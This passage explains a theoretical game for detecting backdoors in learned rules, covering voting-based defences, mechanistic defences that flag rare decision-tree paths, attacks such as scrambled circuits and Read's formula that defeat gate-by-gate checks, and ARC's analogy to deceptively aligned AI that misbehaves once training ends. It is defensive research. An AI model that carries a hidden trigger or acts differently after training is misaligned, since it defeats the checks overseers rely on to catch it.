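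The defender relearns the rule from examples. It draws some inputs from P, labels them with the rule it received, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. It repeats this many times with fresh inputs, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote contradicts the rule's own answer.

Suppose d is 10 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The proof uses about 200,000 inputs for each vote. At least four times in five, f and f* agree on all of these inputs, so the prediction is the same as if the defender had learned from f. The defender's chance of losing the game is at most about 0.015%. If the backdoor changes one answer in 1,000, the defender can use only about 200 inputs for each vote, and this bound rises to about 15%.

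Defence is impossible if the class C is flexible enough. Suppose there are ten possible inputs, all equally likely, and C contains every way of answering them, so that d is 10. The attacker picks f at random and reverses its answer on the trigger, which changes 10% of answers. The defender sees ten random answers whether or not one was reversed, so it cannot detect the change.

The number of examples needed to learn a rule also grows with d, so classes that are easy to learn are also easy to defend. This remains true when the defender has limited computing time, since any class that a fast algorithm can learn has a fast defence. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, the class of all reasonably small logical circuits has no fast defence. The attacker can change one of a circuit's answers and scramble the circuit so thoroughly that no fast method does noticeably better than guessing.

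### Defence by looking at the mechanism

A defender can sometimes avoid learning altogether. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and its depth for that input is the number of tests it applies before returning an answer. If inputs are random bit strings, any particular path with 30 tests has a probability of one in 2^30.

If f and f* give different answers on the trigger, they also disagree on every other input that takes the same paths through both trees. If the backdoor may change only one answer in 2^60, the two paths together must contain at least 60 questions, so one of them must contain at least 30. In a tree with 1,000 endings, a random input takes a path that long with a probability of at most about one in a million. The defender can therefore raise an alarm at any path of 30 or more questions and will almost always be right.

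Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the rule reached its answer. It still relies on rarity, but it looks for a rare path through the tree instead of a rare input. Checking each step separately isn't always enough. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula in which every gate receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a detector that checks the gates one by one finds nothing rare when the trigger arrives. A mimicry attack on pH evades detection in a similar way, by using only familiar short sequences.

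### What the random trigger contributes

In this game, anomalies have a fixed distribution, which they normally lack when an adaptive attacker chooses them. The trigger is drawn at random from P, so Q equals P, and a detector that looks only at inputs can't do better than chance. The defender can still win because the attacker has to change the rule to suit a trigger that somebody else has drawn.

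The voting defence needs this because a learner's error rate is an average over P. A learner that is right on 99.995% of inputs still gets some wrong, and an attacker who could choose the trigger would choose one of those. The proof still holds if the draw is moderately biased. If no input is more than K times as likely to be the trigger as it is to be drawn from P, the bound on the miss rate grows by at most a factor of K. In the example with d = 10 and one changed answer in a million, K = 100 raises the bound from 0.02% to 2%.

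An attacker who chooses freely can make K as large as necessary. The special tag in the language-model experiments is an example, because its designers picked it and ordinary prompts don't contain it. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the detectors in those experiments succeeded. The theorem also gives less assurance than the bank's decoys, because the bank places the decoys at random itself, but a defender usually can't force an attacker to choose a trigger at random.

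ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses this limitation for AI systems that might behave well in training and misbehave once they recognise that training is over. The clues that trigger the misbehaviour would depend on the system's own reasoning, not on a random draw. Learning a new model from examples might also reproduce the problem. ARC therefore doubts that the voting defence would work for such systems. It sees more promise in mechanistic defences, though it has few examples of them.

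ARC suggests other ways to restrict the attacker. One version of the game would limit the attacker to triggers meeting some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another would limit the attacker's computing time. A third would show the defender how the attacker constructed f*, just as developers can observe a network's training. This could help even against scrambled circuits, because a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily recognise the trigger.
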